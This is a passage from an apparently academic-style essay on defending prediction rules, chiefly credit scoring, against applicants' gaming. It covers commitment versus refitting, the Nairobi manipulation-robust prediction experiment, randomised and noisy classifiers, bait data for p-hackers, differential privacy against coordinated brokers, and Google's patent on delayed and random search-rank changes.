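Most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from accounting for manipulation at all. Commitment then reduces the remaining loss by less than a tenth. (In the last two rows, full refits would swing between high and low weights, so the lender would have to average them with older versions to reach the refitted weight shown.) Frankel and Kartik prove that when gaming ability is unrelated to natural action, the committed weight is at least about 79% of the refitted one.

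The gain can be much larger if the worst applicants are the best at gaming. In an extreme case, where applicants' quality and gaming ability have an almost perfect negative correlation, refitting settles on a rule that is nearly as bad as ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is nearly perfect. The advice can reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability. A college, for instance, may want students who are good at preparing for tests, because that skill could help them in later courses.

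### The temptation to refit

Suppose the lender announces a weight of 0.59 and applicants respond to it. When the quarter's data arrive, the lender's analysts find that a weight of 0.74 would have predicted better, reducing the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. Any routine test of the model on recent applicants would favour the change.

If the lender adopts 0.74, applicants game more and the loss rises to 0.370. Further refits give weights of 0.64, 0.71 and 0.67, converging to 0.68. So the lender gains 0.031 until applicants notice, and after the weights settle its loss stays 0.028 higher than before the change. An applicant who expects the lender to abandon the announced weight of 0.59 has no reason to game less, so announcing it doesn't bring the promised benefit.

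A drift limit is only a partial substitute for resisting this temptation. With a cap of 0.01 per update, the weight would rise from 0.59 to 0.68 in about ten updates. With a cap of 0.001, the same rise would take more than ninety updates, or 23 years of quarterly retraining, which is close to commitment in practice. But a cap that tight also keeps the lender close to its starting rule, even if that rule is bad. A lender that started from the naive weight of 1 would spend decades with a worse rule than it would have reached by refitting freely.

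Competition makes commitment harder still. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that uses credit data less than fully is at a disadvantage to its rivals. Borrowers adapt to what banks in general reward, so a small bank that put less weight on the data would predict worse, and its data would hardly improve. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the refitted weight as a forecast of where a competitive market will end up, and suggest that improving on it would take government intervention or collusion. Commitment is more realistic for an organisation that people adapt to directly, such as a dominant search engine or a government that sets eligibility rules.

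### An app that pays people to look rich

In the model, the lender knows how gaming ability varies, but a real lender has to measure it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did so in Nairobi with the Busara Center, a research organisation (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025).

Björkegren and colleagues built a smartphone app that imitated digital credit, in which a lender scores applicants on how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding around that time. These lenders already had a problem with applicants gaming their scores. The researchers cite a news report about a man who spent several months studying one firm's approvals, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid rewards instead.

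The 1,557 participants were adults with smartphones, most of them recruited in public places in Nairobi. The app recorded data such as when they called and texted, which apps they used and how full their battery was, and turned this into over 1,000 measures of behaviour. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a challenge for the coming week, and Busara paid the earnings by mobile money. The amounts were in Kenyan shillings, each worth about one US cent at the time.

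In control weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. These weeks provided a record of natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen amount for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. In the last stage, payments depended on complete prediction rules. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as a high earner, and others rewarded people it classified as intelligent, married or skilled with technology.

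### Putting a price on manipulation

The single-behaviour weeks showed how far people would change each behaviour for a given reward. Björkegren and colleagues assume that moving a behaviour away from its natural level $\underline{x}$ costs a participant an amount that grows with the square of the change. If the rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of the behaviour, her best response is

$$x = \underline{x} + \frac{g\,\beta}{c}$$

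where $c$ is the cost of changing that behaviour and $g$ is her gaming ability. This is Frankel and Kartik's response with a separate cost for every feature.

By these estimates, one extra shilling per text leads a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, while one extra shilling per call leads to about two more calls. People found outgoing messages easier to change than incoming ones, and simple counts easier than complex measures such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day. Participants who described themselves as skilled with technology found manipulation 9% easier. Differences unexplained by the survey were much larger, with someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

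The standard rule used LASSO, a regression method that shrinks weights and drops weak features. It predicted people's characteristics from their natural behaviour and assumed that this behaviour would not change. The strategy-robust rule used the same kind of data, but Björkegren and colleagues chose its weights to minimise the error after each person's predicted response to the rule, allowing for unexplained differences in gaming ability. Both rules used at most three behaviours. The rules for income were as follows, in shillings per action.

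| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c$ | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on sent texts by nearly three quarters but the weight on calls by only 13%. A general penalty on large weights would not distinguish features by how easily they can be faked. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, LASSO first dropped the feature that was hard to fake, because the easily faked one had predicted better before anyone gamed it.

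### Secret and disclosed rules

The researchers randomly varied which rule a participant faced and how much she knew about it. Under a secret rule, she learned only which characteristic the app was trying to guess and how much she could earn. Under a disclosed rule, she also saw the formula in plain words and had a calculator with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn. Once a participant had seen the formula for a characteristic, she never faced a secret rule for that characteristic.

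The table gives the typical error in dollars, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between what a participant received and what her true characteristic would have justified.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| All characteristics, secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| All characteristics, disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Income only, secret | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Income only, disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 |

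When the rules were disclosed, the robust method reduced the error across all characteristics by a statistically significant 11% ($p = 0.021$). For income alone, it reduced the error by 5%, which could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.495$). That comparison had only 90 weekly observations for the standard rule and 74 for the robust one. When the rules were secret, the difference was small and not clearly distinguishable from zero.

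Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%. Switching from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one raised error by only 9.3%. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the robust method removed 59% of the error that disclosure adds, although the standard error on that figure is nearly 19 percentage points.

Secrecy worked well in this setting because people guessed badly. When they knew only the goal, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the rule was disclosed. For example, a participant who wanted to look rich might well have sent more texts, even though the income rule deducted a few cents for every ten. The case of the man with the 30 SIM cards suggests that a determined outsider can still learn a secret rule.

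### How much weight the results can bear

The comparison was fair in an important respect, because it tested both rules on new behaviour by people with money at stake. The robust rule also had the lower disclosed error, $4.11 against $4.68, among people who had not previously been rewarded for the specific behaviours it used.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in an updated online appendix that they favoured characteristics for which the two methods gave sufficiently different rules, a criterion they added after registering their plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation, so the 11% is probably higher than a lender should expect for an arbitrary prediction. The study also lost a week of data to a server failure, and the deployed robust rules relied on preliminary cost estimates. By the final estimates, the median deployed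 rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the final version.

Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so the income rule was little better than paying everyone the same amount. On the cost estimates above, a typical participant's best response to the standard income rule would also have added only about 5 cents to her weekly payment, which averaged $3.34. With so little to gain from gaming the rule, it isn't surprising that the income result was inconclusive.

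The behavioural model overestimated the error of the standard rules when they were disclosed, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was close, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues infer that the method works by avoiding rules that encourage manipulation, and doesn't need to forecast exactly how much people will manipulate. This is encouraging for a lender that can't run a six-month experiment. The researchers also asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs, yet in simulations a rule based on them performed much better than the standard rule for income and about as well for intelligence.

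### Robust rules against repeated retraining

Companies more often keep a rule secret and retrain it from time to time, which *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) calls the industry approach. The Kenya experiment did not try this on participants, but the researchers simulated it with their estimated costs. Retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was slight for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually performed worse than the original rule.

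Björkegren and colleagues invented an example with severe manipulation that shows why a lender might not notice the problem. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded. Retraining reduced the error to 1,491, but it rose to 4,215 in the next round and kept alternating. Each new version still looked excellent on the data used to train it. The robust rule had an error of 7.3 on its training data and 6.9 in use. A lender comparing the two rules on past data would therefore always choose the standard rule, even though it performs far worse in use.

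In another simulation, the learner trained on all the data collected so far, not just the latest round. This resembles averaging, because each new round has less and less influence. Training this way dampened the swings, as averaging does in the theory of performative prediction, but it took several rounds to stabilise and performed worse than the robust rule.

### When the manipulator is an organisation

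Individual participants in Kenya could each earn up to about $10 in a week from a fixed rule. Nothing they did under a complete prediction rule could get them a better rule later, so the experiment has nothing like the broker's furniture loans. It supports accounting for manipulation of the current score, which a drift limit doesn't prevent, but it doesn't test resistance to people who shape the training data over years.

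A lender that never refitted its rule would defeat the furniture scheme, because the loans would never earn any points, but it would also miss every real change in who repays. It would be more practical to commit to a method. The lender could re-estimate its rule every few years, but always choose the weights that work best after applicants respond, rather than those that best fit the latest data. Björkegren and colleagues describe a version of their estimator for organisations that already use a rule. It estimates natural behaviour and manipulation costs together, and requires the organisation to vary its rule at random to observe how people respond.

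A patient broker could corrupt those measurements too. If the lender offered a random group of applicants extra points for furniture loans, the broker could tell her clients to ignore the offer. The lender would conclude that such loans are hard to manipulate and give them too much weight for years, just as the seller who believed a patient buyer's first refusal kept charging too little. No one in Nairobi had much reason to try this, since one person among 1,557 could hardly affect the estimates. The baseline is also easier to corrupt in lending. The researchers recorded natural behaviour before any rule existed, whereas an established lender has only data from people who already wanted its loans.

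A lender can avoid part of this problem by taking costs from market prices, which Björkegren and colleagues suggest as an alternative to experiments. Anyone can find out that a furniture loan costs about €100 to arrange. A robust rule would give such a cheap feature very few points, however well it seemed to predict repayment, so the broker would have much less to gain from planting the pattern. She could still look for a feature that the lender thinks is expensive to arrange but that she can arrange cheaply.

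## Adding noise to decisions, features and training

A lender can also make faking less rewarding by adding random noise. Noise in its decisions, or in the features they are based on, reduces what an applicant gains by looking better now, while noise in training limits how much her record can change the next model.

### A chance of acceptance that rises gently

A fixed cut-off encourages gaming because a small change near it turns certain rejection into certain acceptance. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) study a lender that instead announces a probability of acceptance for each value of a single feature. If the probability rises slowly enough as the feature improves, no applicant gains on balance by changing it.

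For the lender in the earlier example, €5,000 of savings separates people who repay from people who do not. Suppose, using invented figures, that each extra €1,000 of savings costs an applicant half of what a loan is worth to her, and that a tenth of all applicants fall in each €1,000 band from €3,000 to €7,000. The lender rejects everyone below €4,000 and accepts everyone above €6,000, and in between the chance of acceptance rises evenly from 0 to 100%. An extra €1,000 then raises an applicant's chance by at most 50 percentage points, which is worth no more than it costs, so she gains nothing by borrowing from a cousin to raise her savings.

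In exchange, the lender deliberately makes some mistakes. An applicant with €4,500 has a 25% chance of getting a loan she shouldn't get, and one with €5,500 has a 25% chance of being wrongly rejected. Braverman and Garg compare rules by their efficiency, which is accuracy minus the effort that deserving applicants spend on changing their features. The table shows that effort in loans per applicant.

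| Rule | Accuracy | Wasted effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off at €5,000 | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fixed cut-off at €7,000 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance rising from €4,000 to €6,000 | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |

The lottery loses five points of accuracy compared with the €7,000 cut-off, but it saves sound applicants effort worth twice that loss. Braverman and Garg prove that, under mild conditions on the effort needed to change a feature, there is always a rule that achieves the highest possible efficiency and gives nobody a reason to change hers. Any rule that makes people change their features can be replaced by one that gives each person, with her feature unchanged, the chance she would have had after her best change, minus the effort of making it. Sound applicants are then at least as well off as before, and unsound ones get in no more often.

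This result depends on counting applicants' effort as heavily as the lender's errors. In the savings example, if effort counted for less than half as much as errors, the fixed cut-off at €7,000 would be better. A lender that cares only about accuracy would have no reason to use the lottery here. The lottery gets worse as faking gets easier. If applicants could profitably inflate their balances by €4,000 instead of €2,000, the chance would have to rise over a range twice as wide, and the lender would misjudge 10% of applicants instead of 5%.

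### When a lottery is more accurate than any fixed rule

Raising the cut-off works only up to the highest value the feature can take. Braverman and Garg give the example of judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the cut-off has to rise, and once it exceeds the number a study can hold, no fixed rule works well.

A lender can't make a yes-or-no requirement stricter to offset faking, but randomizing decisions can deter it. Suppose half of all applicants have a savings account and deserve a loan, the other half have no account and don't deserve a loan, and opening an account costs half of what a loan is worth. If the lender requires an account, everyone gets one, so any fixed rule accepts everybody or nobody and is right 50% of the time. If the lender always accepts account holders and accepts other people half the time, nobody opens an account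 just to get a loan, and accuracy is 75%. If faking costs a share $c$ of the loan's value, this kind of lottery has an accuracy of $(1+c)/2$. A feature that costs only 10% of the loan's value to fake therefore gives 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the idea to any number of features. The learner chooses a probability distribution over classifiers and draws a new classifier for each person. The best distribution does at least as well as the best fixed classifier, because the learner can put all the probability on one classifier.

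They also give two conditions meant to guarantee a strict improvement from randomising. The best fixed classifier must still make errors once people respond to it, and there must be two equally good classifiers for which no single response is best against both. For example, suppose a lender can check only an applicant's savings or her job history, and unsound applicants can fake either one for 60% of a loan's value. If the lender always checks savings, unsound applicants fake savings. If it flips a coin for each applicant, faking one feature costs 60% of the loan's value for a 50% chance of getting the loan, and faking both costs more than the loan is worth, so nobody fakes either. The lender would not need to randomise if it could check both features every time.

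The proof has a gap, however. It treats people's best response to a classifier as the response that hurts the learner most, but sound applicants may also have to change their features to be accepted. Suppose sound applicants must buy one of two certificates, each costing 60% of a loan's value. Most unsound applicants cannot get either certificate, though a few are indistinguishable from sound ones. A fixed rule that requires one particular certificate works well. If the lender instead flips a coin to decide which one to require, each certificate gives only a 50% chance of a loan, so nobody buys one and the lender rejects everyone. No other lottery over these two rules beats the fixed ones, although both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold. A lender therefore has to check whether a lottery would discourage mostly unsound applicants or mostly sound ones.

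Geary and Gouk also find that learning a lottery takes no more data than learning a fixed classifier. Their upper limit on the error due to limited data shrinks at the same rate for both as the amount of data grows. They warn that existing regulations may restrict randomised decisions.

### The temptation to drop the lottery

When a lottery works, applicants don't manipulate their features, so the data make the lottery look unnecessary. In the example with savings accounts, the lender would see that every account holder deserves a loan and nobody else does. If it stopped accepting people without accounts, its accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%. Once applicants noticed, they would all open accounts, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

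Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation is unavoidable in their setting. Whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule, some other rule would do even better on the data the lottery produces. As with Frankel and Kartik's lender, who faced the same temptation to refit, a drift limit would only slow the change.

A lottery could also conflict with the law, which may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features, as Braverman and Garg point out. Where several institutions hold lotteries, an applicant's overall chance depends on how many she can enter. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent lenders has an 87.5% chance of at least one loan, so an unsound applicant can largely undo the lottery by applying more widely. A single lender has a similar problem if it makes a new draw whenever someone reapplies, which would have made things even easier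 for the German loan officers who kept re-entering an application until it passed. To prevent this, the lender would have to draw once for each applicant and keep the result.

### Whether applicants should see the draw

In the lotteries so far, applicants know the probabilities but must act before the lender draws. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) ask in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* whether the lender would do better to draw first and show applicants the result. They study a learner that sees one applicant at a time and tries to do nearly as well as the best fixed classifier from a given set. An adversary chooses each applicant. In the harder cases, it sees the learner's current probabilities before choosing.

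The main example translates easily to lending. Suppose there are ten certificates, and each candidate rule accepts only people who hold one particular certificate. Acquiring or discarding a certificate costs slightly more than half the value of a loan. Each applicant is either a sound borrower with no certificate or an unsound borrower who already has one.

Ahmadi and colleagues show that if applicants see only the probabilities, the adversary can force an error rate of about 25% in every round, although the best fixed rule would err in at most 10% of rounds. When each certificate has a 10% chance of being the right one, none is worth buying, so the lender rejects every sound applicant. If the lender gives one certificate a high chance of acceptance, the adversary sends an unsound person who holds it. If it gives people without certificates a high chance, unsound holders can discard theirs.

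If the lender draws one of the ten rules at random and then announces it, a sound applicant buys the required certificate and gets the loan. Switching certificates would cost an unsound applicant too much, so she gets the loan only if the draw matches the certificate she already has. The error rate is therefore at most 10%, whichever applicants the adversary sends.

Regret is the learner's extra loss compared with the best fixed classifier. In general, a learner that reveals which classifier it has drawn at random can make its regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. If the adversary chooses all the applicants in advance, this regret is at most of the order of $T^{2/3}(\ln |H|)^{1/3}$, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate classifiers. If the learner reveals only the probabilities, regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

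The algorithm behind that bound sometimes accepts everyone, so that nobody has a reason to manipulate and the learner sees people's true features. With a million applicants and 100 candidate rules, a lender using it would approve about 16,600 loans without screening. Ignoring constants, its error bound is also about 16,600, compared with about 21,500 for a standard algorithm that always screens applicants. With so few candidate rules, a lender might prefer the standard algorithm.

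Ahmadi and colleagues note that an adversary can cause a high error rate even under a lottery that gives nobody a reason to manipulate, the kind Braverman and Garg recommend. The results differ because Braverman and Garg's lender knows its population and can set the probabilities to suit it, whereas an adversary can keep sending the people for whom those probabilities work worst. A broker who chooses which clients to send to which lender has some of that power. Applicants in both models care only about the present decision, so neither model shows whether random decisions, or the random changes in search rank that a Google patent describes, would deter someone who is patiently trying to change the rule.

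### Noisy features

A lender can get the benefits of a lottery without holding one if the features are noisy. In Braverman and Garg's second model, each person has a private signal that determines how likely she is to be qualified, and the institution sees only a noisy version of it. An exam score, for example, depends on how a student slept as well as on what she knows. People can spend money or effort to change the signal, but they can't control the noise.

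In the savings account example, suppose the lender learns who has an account from a credit bureau that wrongly lists half of the people without one. The lender accepts everyone on the list. Someone without an account already has a 50% chance of being accepted, so opening one would gain her only as much as it costs. The accuracy is 75%, the same as with the lottery, but the lender is now following a fixed rule and can't remove the noise because it never sees the clean data. Braverman and Garg therefore see noise as a way to enforce a commitment. They suggest restricting the types of information that institutions receive, which they consider practically and legally easier than making institutions ignore information they already have.

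Noise can also make decisions fairer. Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, but one can inflate its savings more easily. The easier this is for a group, the higher the best cut-off for that group. A lender that uses one cut-off for everyone sets it closer to the best level for the larger group, so it classifies the smaller group less accurately. Braverman and Garg prove this for signals with a bell-shaped distribution and groups that don't differ too much in how hard they find gaming. The result holds whether the smaller group finds gaming easier or harder.

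With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the signal, raising the signal by one unit increases the chance of passing any cut-off by at most $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, or about $0.4/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is large enough, manipulation isn't worth its cost for either group, so differences in cost no longer matter and the lender classifies both groups equally accurately.

Whether noise also improves overall accuracy depends on how much the groups differ. The table shows the lender's improvement over rejecting everyone, as a share of the improvement it would achieve if nobody could manipulate. The values come from Braverman and Garg's formulas for two groups of equal size.

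| Cost of manipulation in one group relative to the other | Clean signal | Noisy signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 88% | 91% |
| Twice as high | 96% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 91% |

Braverman and Garg use the tenfold difference to prove that noise can help. With a twofold difference, the noise removes more information than the gaming did. The formulas also depend on the signal predicting repayment only weakly. If the chance of repaying rises from 0 to 1 over a range of 20 standard deviations, the lender's accuracy in the tenfold case is 53.6% with noise and 53.5% without. Noise can therefore improve fairness and accuracy together, but this result gives no reason to expect a large gain in accuracy.

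### Bait in published data

Noise can also help to expose people who search data for accidental patterns. Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, consider a researcher who wants to find a cause that will pass a policymaker's test. The researcher can p-hack by trying many explanations on the same data and reporting one that happens to fit. This games the test without altering the data.

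In the model, a dataset records an outcome, such as whether each of $N$ people has a disease, and an unlimited number of yes-or-no variables. One variable is the true cause and matches the outcome perfectly, but many others match it by chance. An informed researcher has narrowed the cause down to two candidates, one of which is right, while a p-hacker knows nothing about the cause and searches all the variables. A proposed cause passes if it matches the outcome for all $N$ people in the original data.

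Before publishing the data, the owner flips each entry of each variable with probability $q$. This creates baits, variables that match the outcome in the published data but not in the original. The p-hacker proposes a variable that matches perfectly in the published data, and it passes only if none of its entries were flipped, which happens with probability $(1-q)^N$. With $N = 100$ people and $q = 1\%$, 63.4% of the p-hacker's perfect matches are baits. The informed researcher only has to distinguish a variable that nearly always matches from one that almost never does, so this amount of noise has practically no effect on her.

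If a share $h$ of researchers are p-hackers, the best noise level is

$$q^* = \left(\frac{h}{1-h} \cdot \frac{1}{\binom{2N-1}{N}}\right)^{1/(N-1)}$$

or 50% if the formula gives more than that. With only ten people in the data and half of all researchers p-hacking, the best level is 28%. An informed researcher then still finds the true cause 98% of the time, while a p-hacker's proposal passes only 4% of the time. Without noise, both would always pass.

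The method requires someone to keep the original data for checking. It also becomes less effective with repeated use. If the owner published five versions of the same data with independent noise, a p-hacker could look for variables that match in all five, and these matches would almost certainly be genuine. Echenique and He analyse periodic releases in which the owner tests each finding on the next noisy version. They find that noise helps at first but the owner should eventually abandon it. Their analysis also assumes that the informed researcher has an unusually easy choice, although they report that noise still helps in a harder version if there are enough p-hackers.

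Bait would work against a broker who searches a lender's published loan records for features that earn points by accident, but it would do nothing about the furniture loans, because the broker creates that pattern herself and doesn't need to search for it.

### Noise in training

Differential privacy limits what one record can do to a model. A training procedure $M$ is $\eta$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $A$ of possible results,

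$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\eta}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A]$$

A small $\eta$ means strong protection. At $\eta = 0.01$, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.01.

The definition was designed to protect people's privacy, but it also limits what they can gain by lying. Suppose an applicant expects €5,000 of benefits from the lender's future models if she reports honestly. A false record can change the probability of each possible model by a factor of at most 1.01, so it can raise her expected benefit by at most about €50. If a furniture loan costs her €100, she has no reason to take one out to influence the model. This limit holds even if the lender doesn't know what she wants or which features she can fake.

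A common way to achieve the guarantee is the exponential mechanism. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, credit it to McSherry and Talwar (2007). The mechanism gives each candidate rule a score based on past data, then draws one rule at random, with higher-scoring rules exponentially more likely to be drawn. If one record can change each score only slightly, it also has little effect on the probabilities.

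Like a drift limit, this protection covers only an applicant's influence on later models, so it doesn't stop her from gaming today's score.

### Why the guarantee weakens against organisations

When someone controls $k$ records, the factors multiply, and the limit becomes $e^{k\eta}$. The table shows this limit at $\eta = 0.01$. The last column shows how much Laplace noise, a standard choice, the lender would have to add to a simple count to keep the limit at 1.01 for the whole group.

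| Records under one person's control | Largest factor at $\eta = 0.01$ | Typical noise in a count to keep the factor at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 20 | 30,000 |
| 500 | 148 | 50,000 |

For the broker's 300 clients, the factor is about 20, so the guarantee does not rule out their raising the chance of a favourable model from 5% to near certainty. With 500 records, the chance could rise to near certainty from as little as 0.7%. These are upper limits, and the broker's real influence may be much smaller, but the lender can no longer rely on the guarantee to make her scheme unprofitable.

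More noise would restore the guarantee but make the count too inaccurate to use. To protect a count against 300 coordinated records, the lender would have to add noise of about 30,000, which is more than its 20,000 applicants a quarter. No adjustment to the noise can avoid this conflict, because any noise that leaves 300 dishonest clients hardly able to affect the model also limits the effect of 300 honest borrowers whose behaviour has really changed.

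The lender could instead treat all the records from one broker as a single record, and train on at most ten of them. It would then need to add noise of only about 1,000 to a count. Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, explain that differential privacy allows this because the user decides which datasets count as neighbours. But the lender would discard most of the information from large honest brokers, and a dishonest broker could send her clients through several firms.

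Using the same records repeatedly also weakens the protection. If a record enters ten separately randomised fits, each with $\eta = 0.01$, its total influence on the sequence of results is limited only by $e^{0.1}$. Yang-Zhao and Ng address this problem in epidemic control, where the same person can appear in the data many times. Their program receives noisy counts of healthy and infected people and decides whom to quarantine.

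They find that the cost of privacy falls as the population grows and the guarantee becomes looser, and a simulated epidemic supports this. A large population alone may not be enough, though. Their upper limit on the error includes the term

$$\sqrt{K}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2K}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of health states and $\epsilon$ has the role of $\eta$. The population size does not appear in it. With four states and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this term is only 0.2% below its maximum, so the limit offers little reassurance about a guarantee that strong.

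### Adding a penalty for lying

Even for one participant, differential privacy can still leave a tiny gain from lying, which is enough to justify a lie that carries no penalty. Huh and Kandasamy therefore add a penalty. In each round, their learner randomly chooses between a rule recommended by a private learning algorithm and a "commitment mechanism" that penalises any false report. Participants know the probability of each choice when they report.

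Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.8 but tells the seller 0.7, hoping for lower prices later. In one round out of ten, the seller ignores what he has learned and draws a price at random between 0 and 1. He sells if the reported value is at least as high as the price. If the price falls between 0.7 and 0.8, the buyer misses a purchase she would have liked. This costs her an average of 0.005 in each random-price round, or 0.0005 per round overall.

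If she cares about ten later rounds, each worth at most 1 to her, her lie can gain her at most about $10\eta$ through the learning algorithm. She has no reason to lie if $\eta$ is below 0.00005. She would lose even less from a smaller lie, and if she could change her report by arbitrarily small amounts, no positive $\eta$ would be small enough to remove every reason to lie. Huh and Kandasamy avoid this problem by allowing only discrete reports, such as prices in steps of 0.1.

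Huh and Kandasamy use Hedge, a standard algorithm that works like the exponential mechanism. Earlier research required the whole sequence of choices to be differentially private, which limits accuracy. Huh and Kandasamy require each choice to be private only with respect to the reports before it. They reason backwards from the last round, when a participant reports truthfully because she has no future rounds to influence. In the round before, she knows everyone will be truthful afterwards, so a lie could change only one report in the data behind the final choice, and the penalty for lying outweighs the gain. The same argument applies to each earlier round.

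Compared with the best single rule in a set $\Pi$, regret over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\left(\log|\Pi| + \frac{1}{\beta}\right) T^{(1+h)/2}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much the commitment mechanism penalises a lie, and $h$, which is at least 0 and below 1, measures how far ahead participants look. The learner can consider a huge number of rules, because going from a thousand to a million only doubles the logarithmic term.

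Participants' patience increases regret much more. Over a million rounds, and ignoring the factor in brackets, the average regret per round is 0.001 when $h = 0$, about 0.03 when $h = 0.5$, and about 0.5 when $h = 0.9$. Like delay, the method works well only against participants who discount the future enough, but unlike delay it lets the learner use new reports immediately.

The guarantee also covers only people who act alone. Truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is truthful. A broker who tells 300 clients to lie together breaks that condition. The theorem does cover repeated reports by one person, including a lone participant who plans a long campaign.

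### Private noise compared with a drift limit

A drift limit restricts how far the model can move in total, whereas differential privacy restricts how far each participant can move it. If all 20,000 applicants begin to behave differently, a privately trained model can adapt in one update, while a model with a tight drift limit would lag behind. Differential privacy is therefore attractive when the lender expects sudden real changes and fears many separate manipulators. It is much less useful against one organisation with hundreds of records, whose influence a drift limit can slow even if the lender does not know who controls those records.

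Private noise can also make the model change when borrowers' behaviour has not. Suppose the lender adds fresh noise of about 100 to its count of defaults each quarter. This shifts the estimated default rate by about half a percentage point across 20,000 applicants, but by about 25 percentage points among the 400 with a furniture loan. The points the model assigns to furniture loans would therefore jump from quarter to quarter. The noise has the largest effect on rare features, which are also where the broker has the most influence.

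The lender can combine the two defences. Yang-Zhao and Ng note that processing a private result further does not weaken its guarantee, so the lender can cap or average its noisy estimates and keep the same guarantee for each record. Giving each new estimate a weight of 25% and the old one 75% makes the random swings about 62% smaller in the long run, but the model again takes longer to follow a real change.

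## Google's patent on delayed and random changes in search rank

Google's patent *Ranking documents* (2012), US 8,244,722, describes a defence against people who manipulate search results. The method adds delay and noise to the rank that Google publishes for a web page but does not change the ranking rule. Bill Slawski, who was well known for writing about search patents, names the inventor as Ross Koningstein in *Will Google Use Social Engineering to Fight Search Engine Spam* (2012). Google filed the original application in 2005 and in 2014 obtained a continuation, US 8,924,380, which is a later patent that bases new claims on the earlier description.

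The patent is aimed at tricks such as filling a page with repeated keywords, hiding text by matching its colour to the background, and setting up other sites just to link to the page. With an ordinary ranking algorithm, a spammer learns whether a trick works as soon as the search engine publishes the recalculated rank. She can then keep the tricks that work and drop the rest.

### From the old rank to the target rank

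In the patent, a page's "old rank" is its rank before a change, and its "target rank" is the rank that the ordinary algorithm gives it afterwards. During a transition period, the search engine publishes a series of ranks chosen by a "rank transition function". In the patent's example, spam raises a page's score by 10%, from 0.6 to 0.66, and the published score takes several days to reach 0.66.

The first function works like a weight on a spring with a damper. If $P$ is the published rank and $R$ the target, then

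$$\frac{d^2P}{dt^2} = k_1(R-P) - k_2\frac{dP}{dt}$$

The spring pulls harder the further $P$ is from $R$, while the damper resists fast movement. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the speed and the damping. In the patent's graph, the rank settles after about 70 days.

The second function first moves the rank the wrong way. It applies the same equation to a hidden quantity $y$, and then publishes

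$$P = y - k_3\frac{dy}{dt}$$

Soon after the change, $y$ has gained little but is already rising quickly, so the subtraction outweighs the gain and the published rank falls. In the patent's graph, this lasts about 20 days, and the rank again settles after about 70 days.

### Four responses to the same change

The patent lists delayed, negative, random and unexpected responses. Suppose an owner buys links that should move her page from position 50 to position 10. The patent gives no values for its constants, but $k_1 = 0.01$, $k_2 = 0.2$ and $k_3 = 22$, with time in days, roughly reproduce its graphs. The table uses these values for the delayed and negative responses. The figures for the random and unexpected responses are invented, because the patent has no formula for them. The table also treats positions as if they moved in proportion to scores, although a page's position also depends on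 its rivals.

| Day | No transition | Delayed | Negative | Random | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 39 | 72 | 64 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 26 | 50 | 23 | 50 |
| 30 | 10 | 18 | 31 | 41 | 4 |
| 50 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 35 | 4 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The patent doesn't define an unexpected response separately from the others. Its example shows no effect for several weeks, then a period above the target. The description allows for the initial lack of effect, and one of the claims covers the period above the target.

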